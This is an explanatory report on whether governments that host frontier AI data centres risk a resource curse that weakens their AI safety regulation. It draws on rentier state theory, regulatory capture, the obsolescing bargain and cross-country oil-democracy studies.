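# Do nations that host AI compute risk a resource curse in governance?

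## What it means to host AI compute, and what the resource curse is

AI compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models. A country, state or county hosts compute when such a data centre is on its territory. The resource curse is the claim, which grew out of research on oil and mineral exporters, that dependence on income from natural resources harms a country, either by slowing its growth or by making its government worse. Governments now compete to host the data centres that run the most capable AI models, and some of the same governments may have to regulate those models for safety. Hosting could bring them the kind of income and dependence that scholars have studied in oil states. Nobody has yet tested whether hosting changes a government's ability to regulate AI.

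### Who owns a frontier data centre

A data centre is one or more buildings full of computers, with the electrical and cooling equipment that keeps them running. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of such sites from satellite images and permits, counts neighbouring buildings as one AI data centre if they share a hardware owner or operator and run chips specialised for AI. In November 2026 the largest on its list was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, whose computing hardware draws 1,246 megawatts, roughly what a city like San Diego needs. The 99 sites on the list have a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, including cooling and other overhead, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts.

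Frontier compute means clusters large enough to train or serve the most capable models of their time, and the size required grows quickly. The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At that pace, a record-holding site that never expands is about a fifth the size of the new record-holder two years later, so a place can stop hosting frontier compute even if it keeps all its chips.

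An AI data centre's building, chips and models often belong to different companies. The clearest example is in Abilene, Texas, at the first site of Stargate, a venture of the AI developer OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the investment firm SoftBank. A company called Lancium owns the campus. Another, Crusoe, built eight data centre buildings there and leases them to Oracle, which runs the capacity for OpenAI, according to Baxtel's *OpenAI*, an entry in a trade directory. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Oracle's lease is for 15 years. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI owns the models. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the site's capital cost at $31.2 billion and its hardware's power at 824 megawatts.

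Such layering is normal. Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. This layering complicates regulation for a host. A building permit binds Crusoe, a rule about who may rent chips would bind Oracle, and a duty to test models would fall on OpenAI, which has its headquarters in another state. How much authority a host has over each company depends on the host's laws and contracts.

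### What the host supplies

*Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (Van de Graaf, 2025), an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, reports that the largest data centres go where there is cheap power, plentiful water and fast fibre-optic links, and that land is seldom the limit. Data centres use more than a fifth of Ireland's electricity and about a quarter of Virginia's. Cooling can take millions of gallons of water a day, though some newer designs circulate the same water in a closed loop.

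A host also supplies permission, and how quickly it does so matters more than the price of power. In *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) modelled the returns on a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries. In their model, a one-year delay in the United States cost about $550 million of a lifetime value of roughly $10 billion, while a doubling of electricity prices cost $441 million. They estimated the typical time from project approval to running chips at 22 months in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), not counting any delay from the war with Iran, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The model rests on many contestable assumptions, as they concede, and the ranking of countries is more reliable than any one figure.

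A government that can delay a project has leverage, and could ask for safety commitments in exchange for quick approval. But rival hosts also offer quick approval, and each new condition takes time.

Some operators need less from the host than others. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) reports that at least three of Stargate's seven American sites will burn natural gas in their own power plants to avoid waiting for a grid connection. The host of such a site supplies land, permits and perhaps water, but no electricity that it could threaten to cut off. Tenants can also change their plans. OpenAI had planned to enlarge the Abilene site to 2.1 gigawatts but moved the extra capacity elsewhere. In March 2026 Microsoft took over the neighbouring project, which has two new buildings and its own power plant, according to Fortune (2026). This suggests that a site with available power is not easily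 left without a customer while demand stays high.

### Where the compute stands

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that, since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Phillips-Robins and his co-authors give a similar American share, around 75 percent in 2025, and put the European Union below 5 percent. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the United Nations telecommunications agency (ITU), finds that only 32 countries host the kind of data centres that advanced AI development needs and more than 150 have none. So for now, a study of frontier hosts is largely a study of American states and counties, along with a few foreign governments trying to join them.

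A data centre's users don't have to live near it. *Compute*, a chapter of the World Bank's 2025 report on digital progress, describes compute as "highly tradable across borders" and estimates that the United States supplies 87 percent of the world's exports of cloud computing (computing power that customers rent over the internet). A data centre resembles an oilfield in this one respect, since its host can sell most of the output to foreigners.

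The UAE is the most ambitious challenger. In May 2025 its president and Donald Trump unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest such deployment outside the United States. The Emirati company G42 leads the project, and the first phase, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster, is under construction with OpenAI, Oracle and other American partners. The UAE got access to advanced American chips, and in return agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The terms of hosting thus came from the U.S. government as much as from a company. Iranian strikes in March 2026 damaged three Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain,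 and Emirati officials now expect to spread the later phases over several sites.

Saudi Arabia has similar aims. Humain, a company that the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund backs, plans more than 6 gigawatts, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), a report in the Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah. Both Gulf states present these projects as a way to grow beyond oil and gas, but if hosting compute carries its own resource curse, they would risk a second curse while trying to escape the one linked to oil and gas.

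China builds mainly with its own chips. Huawei owns the chips at its site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that there are 170 megawatts of hardware there, at a cost of $6.4 billion. The site is one of China's largest AI data centres, with about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. The EU's programme for "AI gigafactories" drew 76 expressions of interest in 2025. A year later, no construction had begun, according to Phillips-Robins and his co-authors.

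Countries may want data centres for strategic reasons as well as for tax revenue. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project about Europe's future, argues that foreign companies and governments will hesitate to cut off a continent that owns a large share of the world's compute. This argument depends on ownership, so a host whose data centres all belong to American firms may gain much less protection.

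### Rent, windfalls and the two curses

Economists define rent as income above the amount needed to keep a resource, site or firm in its present use. If a company can produce a barrel of oil for $20, including a normal profit, and the world price is $70, the remaining $50 is rent. A windfall is revenue that a government receives without taxing the general population. Rents and windfalls often occur together, but if the oil company keeps the whole $50, there is rent without a windfall. A rentier state gets most of its revenue from rents paid from abroad rather than from taxing its people's work.

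The source of rent is less obvious with compute. Electricity that a company can use this year is scarce, so whoever controls a site with power can charge more than it cost to provide. That gain might go to a landowner, a utility, a developer or the treasury, and the government receives a windfall only in the last case.

The *economic* resource curse is the claim that countries rich in resources grow more slowly than others. One explanation, known as Dutch disease, is that resource exports bring in foreign money, which pushes up the national currency and local wages. Goods from factories and farms then become too expensive to sell abroad, and the rest of the export sector shrinks. The *governance* curse is the claim that rulers who can live on rents depend less on their citizens' taxes and consent, which weakens accountability, honest administration and the rule of law. A country can have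 either curse without the other. For example, its economy might grow quickly on oil money while its courts and regulators get worse.

Similar resource income doesn't always produce similar government, either. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had broadly similar resource rents per person, a little over $8,000 from 1995 to 2014, and had each lived under one autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109. The comparison is about welfare, not regulation, but any theory of a governance curse has to allow for such different outcomes.

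The curse considered here is a narrow form of the governance curse, in which a host country is lenient with the handful of firms that fill its data centres. This could happen even if its elections remain free and its civil service honest.

### Where the comparison with oil comes from

People have likened digital technology to oil since at least 2006, when the slogan "data is the new oil" appeared. Officials now compare compute to oil too. Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary for economic affairs, said in December 2025 that this century runs on compute and minerals as the last one ran on oil and steel.

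*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026), by a team of computer scientists and a historian, offers the most careful version of the comparison. It examines "sovereign AI", a phrase the chipmaker Nvidia promotes for a nation's capacity to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data and workforce. Companies now sell governments chips, cloud services and models under that label. The paper compares these deals to early twentieth-century concessions, contracts that gave American and European oil companies exclusive rights to land in the Middle East. Aramco, then an American company, described its business in Saudi Arabia as a partnership in building the nation, and Nvidia uses similar language today. In Iran, the Anglo-Persian Oil Company responded to disputes over profits with royalty formulas, which turned a political dispute about who should control the oil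 into a technical one about how to calculate a payment.

The paper acknowledges two differences between AI and oil. Oil companies came to buy something that lay in the host's ground, while AI companies present themselves as bringing the resource with them. Oil is also found only in certain places, whereas Nvidia's chief executive tells every country that it needs its own AI production. Both differences matter for a resource curse. A government that pays for a sovereign AI cluster earns no rent from it, so it risks depending on a supplier who can switch the service off. A host whose rivals can offer the same product also has less bargaining power than a country with a large oilfield. The paper relies on historical parallels and company publications, and does not measure how such deals affect regulators.

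The Intelligence Curse, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, makes a different claim despite its similar name. It argues that AI able to do most human work would turn ordinary countries into something like rentier states. Governments build schools, courts and roads partly because productive citizens pay more tax. If the revenue came from AI companies instead, governments would lose that incentive to invest in people. Drago and Laine suggest watching public accounts for this change. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 percent of state revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia.

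A resource curse that works through the loss of taxable labour does not depend on where the data centres are. A country with no data centres could suffer it if its firms replaced their workers with AI rented from abroad. A curse caused by hosting, by contrast, could arise while everyone still had a job, in a county where one company pays a large part of the property tax. Evidence for one curse is therefore not evidence for the other, although both could occur in a state that lost its income tax base and came to depend on revenue from its data centres.

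### What a government needs in order to regulate

Regulatory capacity for AI safety consists of legal power, information, skilled staff, independence and the will to enforce. A government that lacks one of these cannot compensate with more of another.

Legal power is the right to give an order. A law might require developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, allow inspectors into a data centre, or let an official halt a training run. Many places have none of these powers but do have planning and environmental law, which lets a host block the construction of a data centre but gives it little say over which model runs inside.

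Information means knowing what hardware is on the site and what it is doing. Large data centres need enormous cooling equipment, which is hard to hide, and Epoch AI can estimate a site's capacity fairly precisely from satellite images and permits. But satellite images don't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A regulator needs records from the company that runs the chips or the one that owns the model to find that out. Van de Graaf found that the industry publishes little even about its electricity and water use.

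To use the records, a regulator needs staff who can design a test for a dangerous ability, find the weak points in a company's own safety results, and judge from a log of chip use whether an operator is telling the truth. Oil-producing countries faced a similar problem in the 1970s. New contracts gave them more formal control over their oil, but many could not scrutinise what the companies did. Without that ability, according to a study that Yew and colleagues quote, a country might exercise no more than "token authority".

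Independence is the freedom to decide against an operator without being overruled, dismissed or defunded. This can be hard in the UAE, where an official who ordered the Abu Dhabi campus to stop a training run would be giving an order to the ruling family. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the president's brother and the country's national security adviser.

The last part is will, the readiness to use a power even when that means giving something up. Hosts have shown this readiness over electricity. Singapore stopped approving data centres in 2019 and later resumed only under strict efficiency rules. Dublin's grid operator froze new projects in 2022 unless they could generate their own electricity. The town of Lordstown, Ohio, where Stargate has a site, has banned future data centres. But an electricity shortage hurts local voters, while a dangerous model trained in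 Abilene might do harm on another continent. It is not clear that a host would give up as much to prevent that.

### The question and its two answers

Does hosting compute weaken a government's ability to regulate AI safety, or does it strengthen it?

Hosting AI compute could weaken governance. A government that relies on revenue from a few operators, and fears losing the next project to a neighbour, has reasons not to pass a strict law, fund an inspectorate or enforce its existing rules. Operators can also refuse to build unless the government promises light regulation. On this view, hosting does the most damage to a government's independence and its will to regulate, and the damage grows as the government becomes more dependent on the revenue.

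Hosting could strengthen a country's governance because it puts tens of billions of dollars' worth of equipment within reach of its courts and inspectors, which a country without data centres lacks. Hosting can also pay for expert staff and give them something to inspect. Once an operator has built, it cannot leave without heavy losses, so the host may be able to ask for more after construction than before.

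The same host might both learn far more about frontier AI than other governments do and be less willing to act on that knowledge.

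## Theories of how rent changes a government, and when they fit compute

The oldest explanation of the governance curse concerns taxes. Rulers who need their subjects' money have to offer something in return, and in parts of Europe they ended up offering a parliament. A government with enough oil revenue doesn't need to make this bargain. Moore, in *Revenue, State Formation and Quality of Governance*, calls this idea the fiscal social contract. In what he admits is a very crude summary, governments that depend on broadly levied taxes tend to become more accountable than governments that live on other revenue.

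Hossein Mahdavy, an economist who studied Iran, introduced the term "rentier state" in 1970. *Neo-rentier theory* (Qasem, 2010), a thesis on Saudi Arabia, reports that he counted as rent both oil royalties and the fees ships paid to use the Suez Canal. A government with such income could build on a grand scale without taxing anyone. Mahdavy thought it could also live with great inequality, because people have less reason to rebel when the elite exploits natural resources instead of them.

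The Egyptian economist Hazem Beblawi developed the political side. He wrote in *The Rentier State in the Arab World* (1987) that where there are almost no taxes, citizens are "far less demanding in terms of political participation". The state becomes a distributor of favours. In the early 1950s, for example, the ruler of Kuwait began buying land from leading families at prices that had little to do with its market value, which gave them a stake in the new state. Beblawi also found that free public services in the oil states were usually adequate and sometimes excellent, so his theory predicts weak accountability but not necessarily poverty.

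Some Gulf states have introduced taxes since then. According to Daoud (2026), *A Theory of Everything for the Middle East Political Economy*, these still raise less than 5 percent of GDP, compared with about 25 percent in advanced economies. Gulf leaders have also presented them as a way to collect money from foreigners, and Kuwait has planned to raise fuel prices for expatriates only. A tax on outsiders does little to make a government answer to its own people, and taxes on data centres also fall mostly on outsiders.

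The theory that citizens expect a say in government in return for their taxes has two versions. In one, they demand more say whenever their taxes rise. In the other, they compare what they pay with the services they get, and protest when the services are poor value. Under the first version, data centre revenue would reduce voters' demands only if the host government used it to keep their taxes down. Under the second, spending the revenue on better schools would be enough, even if tax rates stayed the same.

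Voters might still care about AI safety but also gain a financial reason to oppose enforcement. If a data centre pays for lower household taxes, residents lose money when it leaves, and an official who enforces a rule against its operator has to justify risking that loss at the next election. Hosting could therefore weaken regulation in a democracy even while the government remains fully accountable to its voters. The original theory, which was based on monarchies, doesn't account for this.

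### Beblawi's four marks, applied to a host

Beblawi identified four features of a rentier state: rent dominates the economy, it comes from abroad, only a few people produce it, and the government is its main recipient. The Arab oil states of the 1980s had all four. Oil supplied more than 90 percent of their budget revenue, and 2 to 3 percent of the labour force produced 60 to 80 percent of GDP.

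According to Beblawi, how much rent makes a country a rentier state is a matter of judgment, and Mahdavy called any cut-off arbitrary. The political economist Giacomo Luciani did set one, in a chapter of *The Rentier State* (1987). In his definition, as quoted by Qasem, a rentier state gets "more than 40 per cent" of its revenue from oil or other foreign sources, and its spending makes up a substantial share of GDP.

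**Is the income rent?** Most of what an operator spends at a site goes on chips, construction, electricity and wages, which are ordinary costs, not rent. Rent arises where a site has an advantage that others lack. Beblawi, following the classical economists, counted location and climate among such advantages, and for compute the most valuable one is how soon a site can be ready. The delay costs that Phillips-Robins and his co-authors modelled suggest that an operator should be willing to pay hundreds of millions of dollars extra for a site that is ready a year sooner. This rent would disappear if rival sites could connect to power just as quickly, whereas a good oilfield keeps earning rent after others are found, unless the price of oil falls.

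A government can also receive a windfall that isn't a share of rent. A property tax on servers, for example, is a charge on capital, and the operator will pay it only if the site remains worth using. This distinction matters little for the political theories. *Oil, Nontax Revenue, and the Redistributional Foundations of Regime Stability* suggests that oil revenue may not be special, and that foreign aid and other windfalls could have similar effects because they don't come from taxation. A data centre's property tax is legally a tax, so the argument doesn't strictly cover it, but the reasoning can still apply because the tax isn't broadly levied.

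**Does it come from abroad?** Beblawi insisted on this because rent paid inside a country depends on a productive domestic economy, while rent from abroad can support a government whose own economy produces little. The United States as a whole doesn't meet this condition, since its data centres belong mostly to American companies with large domestic markets. A rural American county comes closer, because nearly all the money behind its data centre comes from outside the county. The UAE's income from compute is external if G42 rents out its chips mainly to foreigners, but part of that income is a return on the billions that the Emiratis themselves invested.

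**Do few people produce the rent?** Building a data centre can employ thousands, but running one takes only a small permanent staff, which makes it more like an oilfield than a factory. But Beblawi was describing whole economies. He excluded countries that live on tourism, even though their income comes from a natural endowment, because most of their people work for it. Virginia and Ireland have many data centres, but most of their residents earn their living in other ways.

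Compute differs most from oil in whether the government receives the rent. An oil state owns the oil or at least taxes it at the wellhead, but a compute host may collect a property tax while the profits go elsewhere. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) write in *Position* that AI companies can transfer ownership of intangible assets to affiliates in low-tax countries. They propose taxing AI by use, through a surcharge on the price of each token, the unit of text that a language model processes. The country where the customer lives would collect the surcharge. If many countries did this, they would take a share of AI's profits that a host might have hoped to tax. A state-backed operator such as G42 is the exception, since its profits go to owners close to the government.

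A county with a large data centre might show most of Beblawi's marks while the country shows none. But the county doesn't regulate AI models. In the United States, that power would belong mainly to the state and federal governments, which have much larger and more varied revenue. The data centre's money can weaken safety regulation only if it reaches the level of government that regulates, or if local officials lobby that level on the operator's behalf.

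The UAE differs because it was a rentier state before it had any AI data centres. Daoud argues that Middle Eastern governments are good at finding new rents, including canal fees, land sales, foreign aid and income from sovereign wealth funds. He thinks the funds are meant to preserve the rentier model after oil, because they bring the government foreign income and need few workers. State-owned compute could do the same. In a research note on Arab economies, Malik (2017) proposes an even broader definition of rent that includes remittances and the profits of government favouritism. That definition may help explain slow development. But remittances go to households and don't free a government from relying on taxpayers, so the narrower definition is more useful for judging countries that host compute.

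### Politicians, volatile money and talent

A windfall can distort a democratic government too. In *Political Foundations of the Resource Curse* (2005), the economists James Robinson, Ragnar Torvik and Thierry Verdier modelled a politician who controls a natural resource and wants to stay in office. He extracts it too quickly because he cares too little about the years when he may be out of power. A resource boom partly corrects this, but it also makes office more valuable and gives him more money to influence elections, so he wastes more in the rest of the economy.

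Governments typically do this by handing out public jobs. Iraq's government employs about 40 percent of the workforce and pays twice as much as private employers, according to Daoud, who regards the payroll as a clumsy way to distribute oil money. Robinson, Torvik and Verdier (2013) wrote in a follow-up that the link between public jobs and political support may hold in autocracies too.

Robinson and colleagues expect countries with accountable and competent governments to gain from a boom, and countries without them to risk a curse. A host with audited budgets and contested elections would therefore have some protection against vote-buying, but less against haste. A governor who expects to be out of office in two years can announce a huge data centre now and leave his successors to deal with the tax breaks and the promises of light regulation. This is similar to pumping oil too quickly,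 although the original model doesn't cover this case.

Volatile revenue causes a separate problem. When oil prices fell in 2015, Saudi Arabia was about two years from going broke. In the nineteenth century, Peru treated its income from guano, a fertiliser, as permanent, abolishing other taxes and borrowing heavily. Robinson, Torvik and Verdier say swings in revenue cause swings in budgets and policy, which hurt both voters and politicians. *The Political Economy of Public Income Volatility* (2015), by the same three economists, shows that volatility can improve or worsen a politician's incentives. Uncertain future revenue makes office less attractive, which improves policy, but it also makes the incumbent less likely to win again, so he worries less about damage that will appear later.

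Compute revenue could be volatile even if demand for AI never fell, because chips lose value quickly. Suppose a county taxes chips at 1 percent of their value, and an operator installs $10 billion worth. If the taxable value falls evenly to zero over five years, the county collects $100 million in the first year, $80 million in the second and $20 million in the fifth. The county then depends on the operator to buy new chips. A safety inspectorate that relies on this money would lose most of its budget just when the county was trying to persuade the operator to reinvest.

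Rent can also draw talented people away from useful work. In Torvik's 2002 model, entrepreneurs choose between running a productive firm and competing for a share of rents. When resource income rises, more of them compete for rents, and the economy can lose more from the missing firms than it gains from the resource. Beblawi saw this in the Gulf, where foreign companies could sell only through local agents and nationals earned a living by lending their names to foreign workers' businesses. Kuwait's brokers made fortunes by speculating in land that the government was always ready to buy. Someone who secures a plot and a grid connection to sell both to a data centre developer is doing similar work.

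For AI safety, the more important loss would be the people who could test models for a regulator but can earn far more at AI companies. OpenAI doesn't need to hire them near its data centre in Abilene, though. A government loses these people if it is near the companies' research offices or if they are willing to move, and the location of the data centres has little effect. This mechanism probably fits the home states of AI companies better than it fits hosts.

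### Capture without a windfall

According to the theory of regulatory capture, an industry can shape its own regulation even if the government earns nothing from it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain the regulation they want, because a few firms with a lot at stake will organise and spend money, while millions of voters who each have little at stake will not. Regulators may also depend on the industry for information and for their next jobs.

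AI fits this description well. Frontier developers and chip owners are few, they hold the records a regulator needs, and the benefits of safety are spread over the whole world. Hosting could make capture worse, since officials and operators meet every week over power, water and permits. It could also make capture less likely if inspectors on the site can check the company's account for themselves.

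Capture and fiscal dependence would both produce a lenient regulator, but they have different remedies. If fiscal dependence is the cause, leniency should grow with the industry's share of the budget, and a more varied tax base should help. A captured regulator might be just as lenient even where the data centre pays no tax, so independent experts and limits on staff moving between the agency and the industry would help more than tax reform.

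### The obsolescing bargain

The theories so far mostly predict a weaker host, but the economist Raymond Vernon gave a reason to expect a stronger one in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). Before a mining company invests, it can go elsewhere and doesn't know whether the mine will be profitable, so the government has to offer generous terms to attract it. Once the company has built a successful mine, that risk is gone and its capital is sunk, meaning it can't recover the money by leaving. The government can then raise taxes or tighten rules, and the company will stay as long as it still covers its running costs. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain, because the original terms become out of date as soon as the investment succeeds. Companies know this, so they try to secure promises in advance that the terms won't change.

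A data centre has a great deal of sunk capital, because nobody can move a substation, a cooling plant or a building designed for one kind of chip. Economists call the income that such assets earn above their running costs "quasi-rent". As with true rent, a government can tax or regulate quasi-rent without driving the asset out of use, but only until the owner has to decide whether to replace the asset.

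With compute, that decision comes often because chips need replacing every few years. An owner can also physically move them if the savings justify it. Moving software is easier still, so an operator with spare capacity in another country could shift a training run there and use the first site to answer customers' questions. A company can also build its next expansion elsewhere, as OpenAI did when it dropped its plan to enlarge the Abilene site. The host's bargaining power is therefore highest just after new chips arrive and falls as they age. In 1987, Stephen Kobrin tested Vernon's idea on factories in developing countries and found that companies kept their bargaining power in industries where technology changed quickly, and AI chips are closer to those industries than to copper mining.

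Layered ownership weakens the host further because the model developer, the company a safety regulator most needs to influence, often has the least sunk capital on the site. Long contracts can partly tie the developer to the site, since a developer committed to paying for capacity until the 2040s loses money if it leaves early.

A government that hosts foreign companies may also depend on those companies' home government. The UAE needs American permission to import each new generation of chips, so a dispute with an American company could put its chip supply at risk as well as that company's investment. However, if the US government wanted stricter safety rules, the same dependence would push the UAE towards enforcing them.

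### When a host stops enforcing

A simple calculation with invented numbers can show how dependence and sunk capital work against each other. Suppose a host with an annual budget of $10 billion is deciding whether to enforce a safety rule. The rule would prevent $5 billion a year in harm worldwide, but only 1 percent of that harm would fall on the host, so the host values the rule at $50 million a year. Enforcing the rule also creates some chance that the industry will leave.

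The host enforces the rule as long as the benefit is larger than the chance of losing the industry multiplied by the revenue at stake. It stops at the point where the two are equal:

break-even chance = benefit of the rule ÷ revenue at stake

If the industry supplies 1 percent of the budget, $100 million is at stake and the break-even chance is 50 ÷ 100, or 50 percent. The host will enforce unless it thinks the industry will probably leave. If the industry supplies 40 percent, Luciani's threshold, $4 billion is at stake and the break-even chance is 50 ÷ 4,000, or 1.25 percent. A threat that the first host could ignore would therefore deter the second from enforcing, even if it were probably a bluff.

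Sunk capital reduces the revenue at stake. If three quarters of the revenue comes from equipment that would stay and pay tax anyway, the host with 1 percent risks only $25 million. This is less than the rule is worth, so the host should enforce the rule even if it is certain to lose all new investment. The host with 40 percent still risks $1 billion, and its break-even chance rises only to 5 percent. As the chips age, the share that would stay falls, and both hosts become more cautious again.

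| Share of revenue that would stay in any case | Break-even chance, industry at 1% of budget | Break-even chance, industry at 40% of budget |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1.25% |
| One quarter (old chips) | 67% | 1.7% |
| Three quarters (new chips) | Always enforces | 5% |

Sunk capital also makes a company's threat to leave less believable. A testing rule that cost the companies at Abilene $20 million a year would come to $300 million over Oracle's 15-year lease, about 1 percent of the site's $31.2 billion capital cost. Nobody would abandon the site over that. The companies could more credibly threaten not to build their next site in Texas, because that would cost them much less than leaving Abilene.

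Expected revenue can matter more than current revenue. Suppose the host that gets 1 percent of its budget from data centres, with three quarters of that money secure, expects that share to grow to 10 percent. It then has $925 million at stake, which is $900 million in expected growth plus the $25 million of current revenue that is not secure. Its break-even chance falls from 100 percent to about 5 percent. A government could therefore become lenient years before it depended on the industry, and the reason would not yet be visible in its public accounts.

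The calculation leaves out three things. A host that would go bankrupt without the industry should fear losing it more than the formula implies, which lowers its break-even chance further. If rival hosts adopted the same rule, the industry would have fewer places to go, and each host would be less likely to lose it. A host that enforces only in its own interest can also enforce too little to protect everyone else. With $100 million at stake and a 60 percent chance of departure, the first host would drop a rule worth $5 billion to the world to avoid an expected loss of $60 million.

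### What each theory requires

| Theory | Conditions it needs | Evidence that would support it for compute |
|---|---|---|
| Lost tax bargain | Hosting revenue spares residents from taxes, and reaches the level of government that regulates AI | Voters or officials oppose AI rules in order to protect that revenue |
| Buying support | Politicians can spend the money freely, with weak audits and courts | Public jobs, contracts or favours grow with data centre income |
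| Volatile revenue | The industry is a large part of the budget, and the host has no adequate reserve | Regulators' budgets or rules change when chip investment rises or falls |
| Talent drawn away | Companies or speculators outbid the public service for the same people | Agencies lose technical staff as hosting grows |
| Regulatory capture | A few firms have much at stake, and the regulator relies on them for information or future jobs | Leniency appears even where the host earns little |
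| Threat of departure | Current or expected revenue is large compared with the host's benefit from the rule, and rival sites are available | Hosts relax rules before an investment decision |
| Obsolescing bargain, which favours the host | Much of the capital is sunk, future investment is less important, and the law allows new terms | Hosts tighten rules after construction and operators stay |

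## Cross-country statistics on oil, democracy and institutions

Political scientists have tested the governance curse mainly by comparing oil exporters with other countries. Most measure democracy, because scores for it go back to 1800 and cover nearly every country. Comparable scores for how strictly a country's inspectors enforce safety rules are much harder to find.

### Oil exporters and other countries

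Almost every government in the Middle East was authoritarian, so the region alone couldn't show whether oil was to blame. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) looked at 113 countries worldwide between 1971 and 1997. He used regression to estimate how closely a country's democracy score, from 0 to 10, moved with the value of its fuel exports five years earlier, as a share of GDP. He held constant the country's income, the Muslim share of its population, its membership in the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and its earlier democracy score.

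Countries that relied on oil scored lower on democracy than otherwise similar countries. The estimated loss was about 1.5 points for a country as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait, where fuel exports were about 45 percent of GDP. Metals and other minerals had a similar effect, but food and other farm exports did not. This fits the rentier theory, since farming yields little rent and employs many people. The Gulf monarchies accounted for a good part of the result. When Ross controlled for other differences between the Arabian Peninsula and the rest of the world, the estimated effect of oil fell by about 60 percent.

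The effect also depended on how rich the country already was. Ross imagined a country of 20 million people that discovers oil and exports $10 billion of it a year. After five years, it loses 0.93 points on the democracy scale if its income per person started at $800, but only 0.16 points if income started at $8,000. The first few billion dollars of exports also did more harm than later billions, so there was no sign of a threshold, like Luciani's 40 percent, below which oil was harmless. Both patterns come partly from Ross's equation, which treats each doubling of income as equally good for democracy. Still, large oil discoveries have done no visible damage to democracy in Britain or the United States. If compute worked the same way, it would do little harm to democracy in most of today's host countries because they are already rich.

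Ross reported in a footnote that oil lost its statistical significance when he used fixed effects, a technique that compares each country only with itself at other times. A result is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce it. A dispute over the same issue broke out ten years later.

### The same countries over two centuries

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo argued in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that earlier researchers had mistaken lasting differences between countries for the effect of oil. Suppose a country's colonial rulers left it with weak courts, no parliament and few industries. If it later finds oil, it will be undemocratic and dependent on oil, even though the oil didn't cause the lack of democracy. Comparing the country with itself before and after the discovery removes the influence of anything about it that stayed the same, such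 as the lasting effects of colonial rule.

Haber and Menaldo (2011) studied 53 countries that relied on natural resources, using data from 1800 to 2006. Democracy fell as resource income rose in only eight of them. In 19 the two rose together, and in the other 26 there was no clear pattern. Similarly, in a regression on 163 countries, with and without oil, more oil income was associated with slightly more democracy.

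Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and objected first to the comparison. Most of the 53 countries became more democratic over time, but countries without oil made larger gains, especially after the 1970s. Oil could therefore have slowed democratisation in the 53 countries without stopping it. This is a good objection to the 53 country histories, but it doesn't refute the larger regression, which already included countries without oil.

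Andersen and Ross also thought that Haber and Menaldo had looked for the effect too soon. Haber and Menaldo tested whether oil income in one year changed the democracy score in the next, but constitutions rarely change that quickly. Many oil states also have stabilisation funds, public reserves that keep the budget steady when prices move, so a fall in oil income need not hurt the government that year. When Andersen and Ross allowed five years instead of one, and let the effect of oil differ before and after about 1980, the estimated harm to democracy in the later period was almost five times as large.

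### Who kept the oil money

Andersen and Ross attribute the disagreement mainly to a change in oil's effect on politics in the 1970s. For most of the two centuries in the dataset, countries produced hardly any oil. No country produced $100 worth per person, in 2007 dollars, until Mexico did in 1918. Only four countries produced at least that much in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006.

The governments of oil-producing countries often didn't get most of the rent. Until the late 1960s, seven Western companies controlled most of the oil trade outside the West. They owned or controlled the local producers, shipped and sold the oil themselves, and kept most of the rent through favourable contracts and transfer pricing (setting the prices at which a company's own subsidiaries trade so that profits appear where the company wants them). Then governments renegotiated the contracts or seized the companies'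 assets, most often between 1973 and 1976. By one estimate that Andersen and Ross cite, governments received half of the profits from oil in the early 1960s and 98 percent in 1974, after the expropriations.

If the curse comes from the money a ruler controls, it should have been weak before this change and strong after it. Andersen and Ross compared how often countries with and without oil became democratic in each period.

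| Chance of becoming a democracy in a given year | 1940–1980 | 1981–2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries producing less than $100 of oil per person | 1.67% | 3.70% |
| Countries producing more than $100 | 1.74% | 1.56% |
| Countries producing less than $500 | 1.66% | 3.51% |
| Countries producing more than $500 | 1.90% | 0.74% |

Before 1980, oil made no difference to how often countries became democratic. After 1980, countries with little or no oil became democratic more than twice as often as oil producers. At the rates in the first two rows, a country with little oil would have about a 53 percent chance of becoming a democracy within twenty years, compared with about 27 percent for an oil producer.

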